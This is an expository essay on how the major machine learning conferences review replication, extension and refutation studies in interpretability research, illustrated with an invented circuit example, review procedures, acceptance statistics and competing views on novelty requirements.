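# How machine learning peer review treats replication and extension work in interpretability

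## Interpretability findings, follow-up studies and conference review

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model behaves as it does, mostly by studying its internal workings. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, but they mostly do not understand how the finished network performs tasks such as translating or writing code. Interpretability researchers publish much of their work at three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

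A published explanation of a model can be wrong, or correct for only one model. Other researchers find this out through follow-up work, which includes repeating the study, trying it elsewhere or re-examining it on a larger scale. Researchers disagree about whether the main conferences give this work less credit than it deserves. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what follow-up work can reveal about a finding and how conferences review papers.

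### What a finding looks like

Some interpretability researchers build models simple enough to read directly, and others explain single decisions of a complicated model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which people understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another goal, such as controlling it more precisely. According to the paper, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. When a test fails, they revise either the division into parts or the proposed roles.

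In an invented example, a team gives a small language model the words "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", and the model continues with "Anna". The team wants to know how the model arrived at that name. A typical language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small model may have 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. At the end, the model scores every possible next token.

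After some experiments, the team publishes a claim that three of the 144 heads perform this task. The first detects the name that occurs twice, the second lowers that name's score, and the third copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a subset of components, together with its supposed behaviour, a circuit. Several parts of the claim could be wrong independently. The three heads might matter but do something other than what the team thinks, or they might do what the team thinks while a dozen other heads do it too.

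The usual evidence for a circuit comes from activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs for a given input, and patching means replacing one component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Here the team writes a second sentence, "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "Tom". It then measures the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom". Suppose the difference is +3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second. The team runs the model on the second sentence again, replacing only the third head's activation with the one from the first sentence. If the difference rises to +1.5, the swap has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points that separate the two sentences, or 75%. A head with no part in the task would recover about 0%.

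That percentage depends on how the team designed the experiment. They could have used a different second sentence, patched several heads at once, replaced the activation with an average over many sentences, or measured the probability of the right answer instead of the difference in scores. Any of these might give a different percentage for the same head in the same model.

Heads may also be the wrong parts to look at. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the units that engineers built into the network need not be the units in which it computes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

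x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern in the dictionary, called a feature, and each f is the strength, zero or more, with which that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but for any one token nearly all the strengths should be zero. Training therefore penalises both the error in the rewritten activations and the total of the strengths, and researchers set the relative weight of the two. A heavier penalty on the strengths leaves fewer active features and a worse copy of x. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and label it. In the example, they might find one that is active whenever a name has just occurred for the second time. A follow-up study could examine whether the label is right and whether another SAE trained on the same model would contain the same feature.

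### Five kinds of follow-up work

Suppose the claim about the three heads has been published. Other people can check it or build on it with five kinds of study.

| Kind | What the researchers do | With the three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Repeat the study with the same data, model and method, often with the authors' own code | Download the team's code, run the patching again and see whether the third head still recovers 75% |
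| Replication | Test the same claim with an independent implementation or new data | Write new patching code from the description in the paper, or use a thousand fresh sentences of the same type |
| Extension | Test whether the finding holds for other models, tasks or settings | Look for matching heads in another developer's model, or in German sentences |
| Scaled-up reanalysis | Re-examine the finding on many more models, larger models or far more data | Search fifty models, from tiny to very large, and record where the circuit appears |
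| Refutation | Report, as the main result, that the claim is wrong or overstated | Show that the model still answers "Anna" with all three heads switched off |

The boundaries between these kinds of study are not sharp. No agreed number of models separates an extension, which might try one more, from a scaled-up reanalysis, which might try fifty. Refutation is the only kind defined by its result, so a team that tries to replicate a claim and fails may end up writing a refutation. Many papers also combine kinds, for instance by replicating a circuit in the original model before looking for it in others.

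Some research communities use "reproduction" to mean rerunning the original materials and "replication" to mean an independent test, while others reverse the two meanings. Machine learning researchers often say they have "replicated" a paper when they have downloaded its code and obtained the same numbers. Under the definitions in the table, this is a reproduction.

The difference matters because a rerun repeats every mistake in the original code. For example, some names take up one token and others two. If the team's program ignores this, it will swap in activations at the wrong position in some sentences, and anyone who reruns it will get the same 75%, error included. A researcher who writes the program from scratch has to decide how to line up the tokens and will probably notice the problem. Even if nobody notices, the new program may return 40%, which gives the two teams a reason to compare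 their code line by line.

Writing new code also exposes choices that the paper leaves out. A paper may report patching in activations "from a contrasting sentence" without giving the rule for constructing that sentence, so an independent researcher has to invent a rule. If the result is much the same, it does not depend on that detail, and if the result disappears, the original claim was narrower than it looked.

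A rerun is still useful because it shows that the published numbers came from the released code and can be produced on someone else's machine. A failed reimplementation does not by itself refute the original result, since the error may be in the new code. But agreement between two separately written programs is much stronger evidence about the model than agreement between two runs of the same program.

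Conference reviewing normally includes neither check. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook encourages authors to submit their code but accepts reasons for withholding it. Reviewers do not have to read supplementary material or run any submitted code, and they judge the paper mainly from its text.

### How a conference judges a paper

The three main venues follow much the same procedure. For its 2026 conference, for example, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and a decision date of 24 September, about twenty weeks later. Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for reviewing. They upload an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility.

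The organisers then match papers to reviewers, who are other researchers and often authors of competing submissions. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. The system keeps a paper away from anyone who has shared an institution or written a research article with its authors in the past three years. A paper usually gets three or more reviewers, who work independently at first. At NeurIPS each reviewer writes a report and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence.

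An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees the reviews of a batch of papers. ICML expects its area chairs to be able to judge a submission's contribution and importance relative to prior work, and to recommend acceptance or rejection. Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, the area chair reads the reviews before the authors reply and writes a first summary of the issues they would have to resolve for the paper to be accepted. Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may report new results, but they cannot change the paper during this period. Reviewers and the area chair can then ask the authors further questions, and in a last phase they discuss the paper privately.

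The area chair then recommends a decision and explains it. An area chair who wants to overrule a unanimous set of reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs, each responsible for about ten area chairs, compare recommendations to keep standards consistent. The program chairs, who run the process, make the final decisions.

The outcome therefore depends on the chairs' judgment as well as the reviewers' scores. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), when reviewers disagreed, the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. Some papers were accepted because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers. Others were rejected despite high ratings because an area chair found a serious fault after the authors had replied.

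Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and send it elsewhere, and the handbook's sample wording for a paper heading for rejection encourages this. They may not submit it to two conferences at once, so each attempt has to finish before the next begins. The next conference appoints new reviewers, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews. A paper shown at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, can still be submitted to the main conference if the workshop does not formally publish its papers.

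Only part of this record is public. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so it is the best source for comparing the two groups. Its 2026 reviews need some care, though, because the final scores leave out any change of mind prompted by the authors' replies. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. According to ICLR's retrospective (2026), the organisers then reset all scores to what they were before the replies, froze the discussion and assigned every paper to a new area chair.

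### Submissions, acceptances and careers

All three conferences have grown very fast. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. A fact sheet from ICLR (2026) records a rise of more than two thirds in a single year. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions to its main track. That is about twice the 12,107 that Paper Copilot, an independent statistics site, lists for the year before in its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

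| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

Roughly one submission in four gets in, but the rate depends on which papers are counted. The 27% in the table is a share of everything submitted to ICLR in 2026, including 5,042 papers that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers removed for breaking rules. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received an accept or reject decision. Anyone who compares the success of follow-up papers with "the acceptance rate" needs to know which figure applies.

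ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, a little under four per submission and about four per reviewer. NeurIPS had about thirteen papers per area chair in 2025. Acceptance varies a good deal between area chairs' batches. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao describes handling sixteen papers and recommending one for acceptance, compared with about four expected at the conference-wide rate. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited each author to twenty submissions, and new authors to one.

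Authors tolerate all this because acceptance matters so much to their careers. In machine learning, the leading conferences play the role that leading journals play in most other sciences, and people who select doctoral students, hire researchers or award grants commonly look for papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A student has only a few years to publish there, and a rejection can delay a paper by most of six months.

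Because researchers value acceptance, conference organisers can use rejection as a penalty. NeurIPS can reject a reviewer's own paper for gross negligence in reviewing, and did so in 11 cases in 2025. After the leak at ICLR revealed who was reviewing which papers, the organisers received reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

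Anyone can still read and cite a rejected paper if its authors have posted a preprint, a public version outside the conference, which they may do before or during review. Rejection denies them the conference credential and the chance to present there, and if they resubmit, they wait months for another round of review.

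## Three views of how the main venues treat follow-up work

Researchers who re-examine published findings often complain about how NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR treat their work. Some think that reviewers and conference rules give follow-up work too little credit. Defenders of the conferences reply that the standards are sensible and that many rejected papers did not meet them. A third explanation is that the three venues reject about three in four submissions, partly by chance, so authors of every kind complain of unfair rejection. Most of these arguments concern machine learning as a whole, and very few people have made them about interpretability in particular.

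### The case that venues undervalue follow-up work

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the fullest version of this case. Their premise is that reviewers sometimes let flawed papers through and that conferences sometimes give those papers prizes. In 2022, for example, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper on condensing a training dataset into a much smaller one, a method its authors said also protected privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. A year later, ICML gave the same award to a paper on training networks without setting a learning rate by hand. Francesco Orabona, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, claimed that other researchers had established its main contribution eight years earlier.

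Other errors spread because people build on them. An influential OpenAI paper on learning to summarise text presented a loose upper bound as an exact formula for how far a model's outputs shift when someone samples several answers and keeps the best. Later studies relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether correcting it changes those studies' results.

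One of their examples comes close to interpretability, since it concerns what goes on inside trained networks. A *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position developed activity patterns like those in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and other critics found that these patterns came from subtle choices in how the researchers set up the networks, not from the task.

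A critique can also leave the original experiment undisputed. Several groups predicted that AI models would degrade quickly if they were trained on the output of earlier models. Critics, again including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, showed that this held only if each new model was trained only on the previous model's output. Models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data degraded little or not at all.

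These cases show that prominent claims can be wrong or too broad, but they are weaker evidence that conferences reject corrections. NeurIPS published a critique of the brain-like patterns in 2022. Carlini's reply was a preprint and Orabona's was a blog post, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not report that a conference had rejected either one.

Their second premise is that the large machine learning conferences, unlike journals, generally have no editorial board that can retract a published paper or attach a correction to it. Nobody can force authors to withdraw an accepted paper. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing could remove the need for corrections, because reviewers are unpaid, qualified ones are scarce, and they have a few weeks for work that may take much longer.

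A critic has several poor options. One is to say little. Keller Jordan found that a paper proposing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, had compared it with a badly tuned alternative. Jordan mentioned this on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying that the research community would not value a publication about it. Another option is to wait until the problem is too big to ignore. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than sixteen prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which networks learn by trial and error, when some of the papers were already six years old. Many of the claimed improvements were not improvements, and other researchers had spent years building on them.

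Critics can also comment publicly on OpenReview while ICLR is reviewing a paper. Schaeffer did so in 2024, alleging that contrary evidence had been deliberately left out of one submission. By his account, the area chair decided to reject the paper but was overruled, and the paper received a spotlight, a mark of distinction. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that there are probably two sides to each of these stories. Smaller venues also accept critiques, but fewer people read them. The online journal Distill published a response to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and the response has about 2% as many citations as the original. Most critiques probably get fewer citations than their targets, so this figure would be more informative alongside the citations of a similar critique at a main venue.

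That leaves blogs and social media, where nobody independent checks the criticism and an author's following can matter more than the argument. The criticised authors have an advantage there because their paper, unlike the blog post, has passed peer review. They can deny the problem until people lose interest.

The third premise bears most directly on reviewing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that critical papers sometimes get into the main conferences and even win awards, as Agarwal's did, but they think these papers have a harder time. A reviewer who never cared about the original claim is unlikely to be excited to learn that it is false, and one who worked on it may be hostile. Andreas Kirsch submitted a reproducibility study to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that invites such work, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. Schaeffer and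 colleagues acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience here because systematic evidence is scarce. They propose a conference track for refutations.

A group of psychologists tests neural networks as models of human vision, and their papers show that particular networks fail where earlier authors had claimed success. They report that editors and reviewers, both at the main venues and at journals, rarely dispute the failures but object that the papers do not fix the problem, or that some other network might succeed. The psychologists think these objections misunderstand falsification. If a paper draws a conclusion from one model's success, they argue, a critic should only have to undermine that conclusion, not build a better model or rule out every future one. They want conferences to publish only compelling demonstrations of failure that bear on important claims.

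The same demand would heavily burden refutations in interpretability. Suppose somebody switches off the three heads in the published circuit for "Anna and Tom" and the model still answers "Anna". That result seriously undermines the published explanation, even if the critic can't say which heads produce the answer. A reviewer who insists that the critic find the true circuit is asking for a second, much longer project.

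The psychologists' evidence is less clear-cut than their argument. One of their complaints is about a paper ICML rejected, on whether image-generating models can handle new combinations of familiar properties. One reviewer did count the lack of a remedy against it, but the editor wrote that a remedy was not necessary for acceptance and asked for a more thorough investigation. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), which examined the same kind of failure, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS and may be a revised version of the rejected paper.

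Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the problem starts before anyone submits a paper. Checking somebody else's experiment takes time and money, and researchers with deadlines gain more from a novel paper of their own. What Lan and colleagues call "cleaning work" brings little prestige and does little for a career, especially when it concerns one small part of a paper. So useful results, such as an extra test in which someone switches off a component or a single circuit found with a known method, stay in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues illustrate the need for checking with two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same behaviour in conflicting ways until a third reconciled them.

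Lan and colleagues, however, argue mostly that these results lack rewards, and they do not accuse reviewers of misjudging them. They describe some of the results as too minor for a paper and want a shared online platform to hold them. The rewards could be missing even if a conference applied its criteria fairly.

The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), a programme for reproducibility papers that began in 2018, blame the criteria more directly. They write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that the field's usual measure of novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies, which propose no new architecture, beat no record and introduce no dataset. Participants in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) describe the same problem in a neighbouring field, and one recalls reviewers asking "what's the novelty in this?"

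Two older essays suggest why novelty might carry so much weight. According to Princeton CITP's *How to constructively review a research paper*, hiring and promotion committees look for cleverness, so venues that select for it gain prestige, while careful, methodical papers lose out. In *Novelty in Science* (2022), the computer vision researcher Michael Black thinks many reviewers mistake complexity and technical difficulty for novelty, and dismiss a simple idea as obvious once somebody has explained it to them. A reviewer with these habits would see little merit in a replication, which is meant to change the original method as little as possible.

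### The case that the standards are reasonable

Defenders of the standards can argue that a conference has room for a limited number of papers, and its readers have time for even fewer. A paper that only confirms what most readers already believe takes the place of one that might have told them something new. Program chairs can therefore think a replication is well worth doing and still doubt that thousands of people need to read about it.

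Chris Drummond, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, made a sharper version of this argument at an ICML workshop. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) uses "replicability" for an exact repeat, which is called reproduction here. He thinks an exact repeat is "not worth having" and good for little more than catching fraud. In his view, a second experiment that agrees with the first is stronger evidence when the two differ more.

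His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as an irregularity in Jupiter's motion. Repeating the observation could not have shown which explanation was right, because both predicted the same eclipses. More than fifty years later, James Bradley's study of apparent shifts in the positions of stars, which did not involve Jupiter's motion, convinced most scientists.

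Drummond's argument is a reason to give reruns of existing code low priority, but not to mark down independent replications or extensions to other models. If anything, it favours them. He also wanted more room for disputes, and suggested that a leading machine learning journal open a letters section with a different standard from its ordinary papers. One group of authors had written a reply to their critics that the journal had not published, and he wondered whether the editors had found it not novel enough.

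A more recent defence concerns how authors write. In *How not to complain about peer review*, Ryan Marcus (2026), who works on data systems, argues that for a reader, the product of research is the paper and the insight it conveys. If three knowledgeable reviewers all miss the main point, he takes that as evidence that the paper does not convey it well. Marcus grants that reviewers can be careless, random or unfair, and he is not writing about replications, but his point applies to them too. Readers who are told "We tested the three heads in another model" also need to know what they should now believe about the heads that they did not believe before.

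The official criteria leave room for follow-up work. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that originality does not require a new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Its *Call For Papers 2026* encourages authors to analyse existing methods in depth and to examine their limits beyond the original work. This comes close to inviting papers such as a scaled-up reanalysis of a published circuit.

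NeurIPS (2026) has also begun asking authors in its main track to choose a contribution type, one of which is Negative Results. Its guidance for reviewers directly addresses the psychologists' complaint by not requiring authors who report a negative finding to offer a way to mitigate it. The conference lists a 2016 study by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues among its model papers. Most researchers at the time thought that deep networks performed well on new data for the same reasons as older kinds of model, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations could not be right.

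A negative result must contradict a popular belief, matter to many people and rest on deeper analysis than a report that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. A team that failed to reproduce the 75% for the third head would have to explain the failure and show that the circuit mattered to many researchers in the first place. Careful confirmations do not fit this category, so they have to compete with the general submissions and report some new insight. The rules therefore require a kind of novelty, and the two sides of the argument disagree over whether a well-tested old claim should be enough.

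Written criteria are also weak evidence of how reviewers apply them. The NeurIPS program chairs for 2025 were optimistic that, on balance, their decisions matched the standards of earlier years, but that would not satisfy critics who object to those standards. The conference still published criticism of itself. Its 2025 position paper track accepted a paper by Schaeffer and colleagues arguing in favour of refutations, one of only 40 accepted out of 496 considered (NeurIPS, 2025). Reviewers may, however, be more receptive to an argument for refutations than to a refutation itself.

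Another part of the defence is that many follow-up papers deserve rejection because their experiments are weak, though no prominent researcher seems to have argued this in print about interpretability. If an extension to one more model gets a different result, the cause could be the model, the prompts or the way the team measured the effect. Reviewers are right to ask for controls in such a case, even if the team concludes that nobody values replication. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a team that attacked a defence against adversarial examples, found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. A more lenient standard would let more such mistakes damage sound work.

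Good reviewers have improved interpretability papers. The sentence about Anna and Tom is an example of indirect object identification, a task for which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They originally described the task as completing the sentence with the right name. A reviewer for ICLR 2023 noticed that their experiments measured only whether the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one, which it could do while scoring some third word higher than both.

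The reviewer also questioned the average that the team used to compare the circuit with the whole model. If the circuit's score difference is too large on some sentences and too small on others, the errors can cancel out in the average. Before publication, Wang and colleagues corrected the description of the task and toned down several strong claims. A researcher who had helped them answer the reviews had a better opinion of academic peer review afterward.

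That reflects well on reviewing, but the reviewer was judging an original finding, so it is weak evidence about how follow-up papers fare. The later history of the circuit even supports the other side. Lan and colleagues recount that a researcher retested it with a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original score difference, a result that appeared in a comment on a web forum. Wang and colleagues could not have used that method in their own experiments, because their results inspired it.

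### The case that chance and volume explain most rejections

A rejection may be only weak evidence about a paper, although both of the previous arguments rely on it as evidence. Suppose that every submission, whether follow-up work or not, had an independent 27% chance of acceptance, roughly the rate at ICML and ICLR in 2026. The chance of three rejections in a row would be 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 39%. If a hundred replications were each submitted up to three times, about 39 would be rejected every time, even if no reviewer was biased against replications.

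A paper's chances of acceptance depend partly on its quality, but there is plenty of evidence that one committee can accept a paper that another rejects. This evidence includes two experiments in which NeurIPS sent papers to two separate committees. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates from the public scores that two committees at ICLR would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated a conference with first-round reviews as noisy as those for ICLR 2027. When they reran it with new reviewers, 47% of the papers accepted the first time were accepted again, compared with 32% if papers were picked at random. Papers in the top tenth were rejected a quarter of the time. They do not call this a lottery, because better papers were still more likely to be accepted.

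The number of submissions adds to the problem. *Position* (2026), which proposes a credit system for reviewers and is separate from Schaeffer's paper, describes how having so many submissions leaves less attention for each and pushes people towards shortcuts such as relying on the scores. Senior area chairs may also have to reject borderline papers, or papers that reviewers were inclined to accept, only because the conference is full. Some have protested publicly.

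The main venues also reject original work, which a prejudice against replication cannot explain. Schaeffer and colleagues collect several examples, although they use them to show that reviewing is fallible. NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way of training a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR at first rejected the paper on Adam, a very widely used optimiser, and then reversed the decision. In 2024, NeurIPS rejected a paper that became one of ICLR's best papers of 2025, and its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

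A lukewarm reviewer has to give some reason, and for a replication the easiest one to write is "limited novelty." Authors looking for an explanation may see that phrase in several reviews and conclude that a lack of novelty decided the outcome. The same reviewer, if lukewarm about a new method, might have cited a missing baseline.

Neither Huang nor Arbuzov and colleagues discuss follow-up work, and their results do not support inferring "no special bias" from noisy decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common, and Huang also estimates it from the scores alone. Their methods can therefore measure how much reviewers differ, but cannot detect a bias that all reviewers share. If every reviewer took a point off for low novelty, the deduction would count as lower quality under both methods.

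Noise can also make a small prejudice more damaging. At ICLR 2027 a paper typically had three reviews on a four-level scale, so many papers had the same average. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, 21% of papers were on the acceptance line, with scores such as 2, 2 and 3. If one reviewer lowers the 3 to a 2 because the work is "only" a replication, the paper drops below the line. The rejection would then be due to both the chance that put the paper so close to the line and the reviewer's attitude to novelty.

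Heavy workloads may even encourage this attitude, because a reviewer can tell in a minute that a claim has appeared before but needs hours to judge whether a team has reimplemented an experiment correctly.

### What divides the three views

The three explanations overlap, and someone could reasonably accept part of each. But they predict different answers to five questions that evidence can address.

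| Question | If venues undervalue follow-up work | If the standards are reasonable | If chance and volume explain most rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers penalise low novelty? | Yes, even when the experiments are sound and the claim matters | Mainly when the paper adds no insight | Perhaps, but the effect is small beside ordinary disagreement |
| How much of a rejection is chance? | Some, but follow-up papers still do worse on average | Some, but weak papers fail more often | A great deal for any paper near the line |
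| What happened to real papers? | Strong follow-ups failed repeatedly or ended up in less visible places | Reviewers named real faults, and authors who fixed them got in | Papers got in on a later attempt with few changes |
| Does follow-up work change conclusions? | Often enough that neglecting it is costly | Seldom when it only repeats a study, more often when it adds analysis | Either answer would fit |
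| Do separate venues suffice? | Only if they carry similar prestige | Largely, for sound work of narrower interest | They help by adding places and relieving reviewers |

Acceptance rates alone are not enough to answer the third question. Authors who expect harsh reviews may submit only their best follow-up papers and post the others online, so the submitted papers could match the average acceptance rate even if reviewers were marking them down. The sample can also be biased in the other direction, because replication is a common exercise for students, and a batch of first attempts would do badly even with the fairest reviewers. A useful comparison therefore has to consider the quality of the experiments and the reviewers' comments as well as the decision.

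The fourth question does not depend on whether reviewers are fair. The field would lose little by leaving follow-up studies as preprints if they nearly always confirmed the original claims about circuits and features. But if they regularly narrow or overturn those claims, a conference that rejects them, however consistently it judges papers, leaves other researchers relying on findings that someone has already shown to be unreliable.

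One separate venue, the reproducibility challenge, became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, and its papers must first pass review at TMLR. The organisers hope that a place at the main conference will make the work worth a researcher's time, but it will do so only if hiring committees and supervisors treat a paper in that track like any other.

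## Whether reviewers mark down work that is not new

None of the three main venues requires a paper to introduce a new method, but all of them ask for something new and give reviewers much freedom to decide what counts. A reviewer who marks down a replication therefore may or may not be breaking the rules.

### The written criteria

Authors in the main track of NeurIPS 2026 chose one of five contribution types. These are General, which covers most papers; Theory, for proofs; Use-Inspired, for work designed around a particular real-world need; Concept & Feasibility, for highly novel ideas too large to validate in one paper; and Negative Results. Reviewers fill in the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission. A confirmation of a published finding would normally go under General.

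NeurIPS gives reviewers of General papers a list of questions but does not set a minimum number of favourable answers. Under originality, reviewers consider whether the work offers new insights, deepens understanding or highlights important properties of existing methods, and whether it is clear how it differs from earlier work. Under significance, they consider, for example, whether other people will build on the work and whether it offers "unique conclusions about existing data". They score how well the evidence supports the claims separately, under quality.

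The bar for originality is higher for Negative Results, because the result has to be surprising. NeurIPS says a paper would not qualify if it proved that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight boundary, cannot separate groups whose true boundary is curved. Such a paper could be rigorous, clear and important, but readers would already know the result or be unsurprised by it. One of the conference's model papers, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves instead that a risk score cannot satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

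Suppose a team studies the three heads that complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop" again, using its own patching code and a thousand new sentences, and finds that the third head recovers 74% of the difference, where the original paper reported 75%. The new paper should get a good mark for quality. For originality, the team can argue that it deepens understanding, since readers can now be more confident that the result did not depend on the first team's code or sentences. A strict reviewer can answer that nobody's understanding of the heads has changed. The guidelines allow either view. The team would have a stronger case if it had also varied the contrasting sentences and found which choices change the percentage, because that is plainly an insight about an existing method.

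Now suppose the team tries sentences with three names, and the three heads no longer account for the answer. Most specialists had suspected this, but nobody had checked. The paper would do badly on originality if submitted under Negative Results. General would be a better choice because it does not require a surprising result, but the team has to choose before it knows what its reviewers expected. The linear classifier example is not much help here, because anyone can prove that a straight line will not follow a curve, whereas a suspicion about a circuit may be wrong. Until somebody tests that suspicion, other researchers may go on citing the original claim without the restriction.

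A surprising failure fits the rules best. If the model still answers "Anna" with all three heads switched off, and many researchers believed in the circuit, the team has a strong Negative Results paper as long as it can explain what happened. But the reviewers may have believed in the circuit too. In an experiment published in 1977, Michael Mahoney gave reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same procedure but different results. As Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recount in *Prior and Prejudice*, reviewers were significantly harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. The experiment did not take place at a machine learning conference, but there is no obvious reason why machine learning researchers would behave differently.

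ICML describes originality in nearly the same words as NeurIPS. In 2025 it collected comments on originality under "Other Aspects", but in 2026 its reviewers gave originality a mark from 1 to 4, alongside marks for soundness, presentation and significance. ICML also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, since a paper can be correct and rigorous even if its contribution is modest. This should protect a replication's mark for soundness, but it may not protect the overall recommendation. For a plain "accept", a paper should have high impact in at least one sub-area, or moderate to high impact in several. One of ICML's examples of a "strong reject" is a paper with well-known results. An unsympathetic reviewer could put a replication in that group, even though a well-known claim may have been published only once, by one team, and not yet been tested well.

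ICLR asks for "new, relevant, impactful knowledge" and says that a paper does not need state-of-the-art results. It also gives reviewers two sample reviews. The negative one lists four reasons for rejection, none of which is lack of novelty: weak justification for the algorithm, no clear demonstration that the problem exists, confusing experiments and imprecise writing. The favourable one does question whether an earlier paper had already proved one of the theorems. One of the ICLR chairs' three stated aims for their 2027 submission policies is to focus reviewers' attention on work that is likely to have an impact. A team that confirms an existing claim will find it harder to promise impact than a team with a new claim.

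Even venues that welcome reproducibility papers require more than a check of earlier results. TMLR has a certification for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work, but these papers must go "beyond simple verification" and add significant value, for example through further baselines or analysis.

### Three meanings of "limited novelty"

A reviewer who writes "limited novelty" may mean that the paper has no new method, adds no new knowledge, or reports a result the reviewer expected. Authors often cannot tell which, and the rules treat the three complaints very differently.

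Nearly every replication lacks a new method. NeurIPS and ICML both say that originality does not require one, so a reviewer who rejects a paper only for lacking one is ignoring their instructions.

A lack of new knowledge is a legitimate objection at all three conferences. Whether it applies to a confirmation depends on how much readers doubted the original claim. Suppose they thought it had a 60% chance of being right, and that a careful replication would succeed 90% of the time if the claim were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a claim after a piece of evidence, a success would raise the 60% to

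(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%

and a failure would lower it to about 16%. If readers had been 95% sure from the start, a success would only have raised that to about 99%. A reviewer could reasonably say that the replication adds a lot in the first situation and very little in the second.

An expected result can still be informative. With the same numbers, readers who gave the claim a 60% chance of being true would have given the replication a 62% chance of succeeding. Its success would not surprise them, but it would remove about two thirds of their doubt about the claim. Reviewers may also overestimate how well they could have predicted a result they have just read. Under the official criteria, a lack of surprise is a fault in itself only for Negative Results.

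Real reviews mix these meanings. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) contains remarks about novelty from reviews for ICLR 2026. One reviewer praised a paper for defining a completely new problem, another for being the first attempt they had seen at a particular technique, and a third for its unusual use of historical archives. A critical reviewer pointed out that a paper's method made the same kind of change as an existing one to LoRA, a way of adapting a large model with little compute. A replication of a circuit would earn none of this praise, and a similar criticism would apply to it almost by definition.

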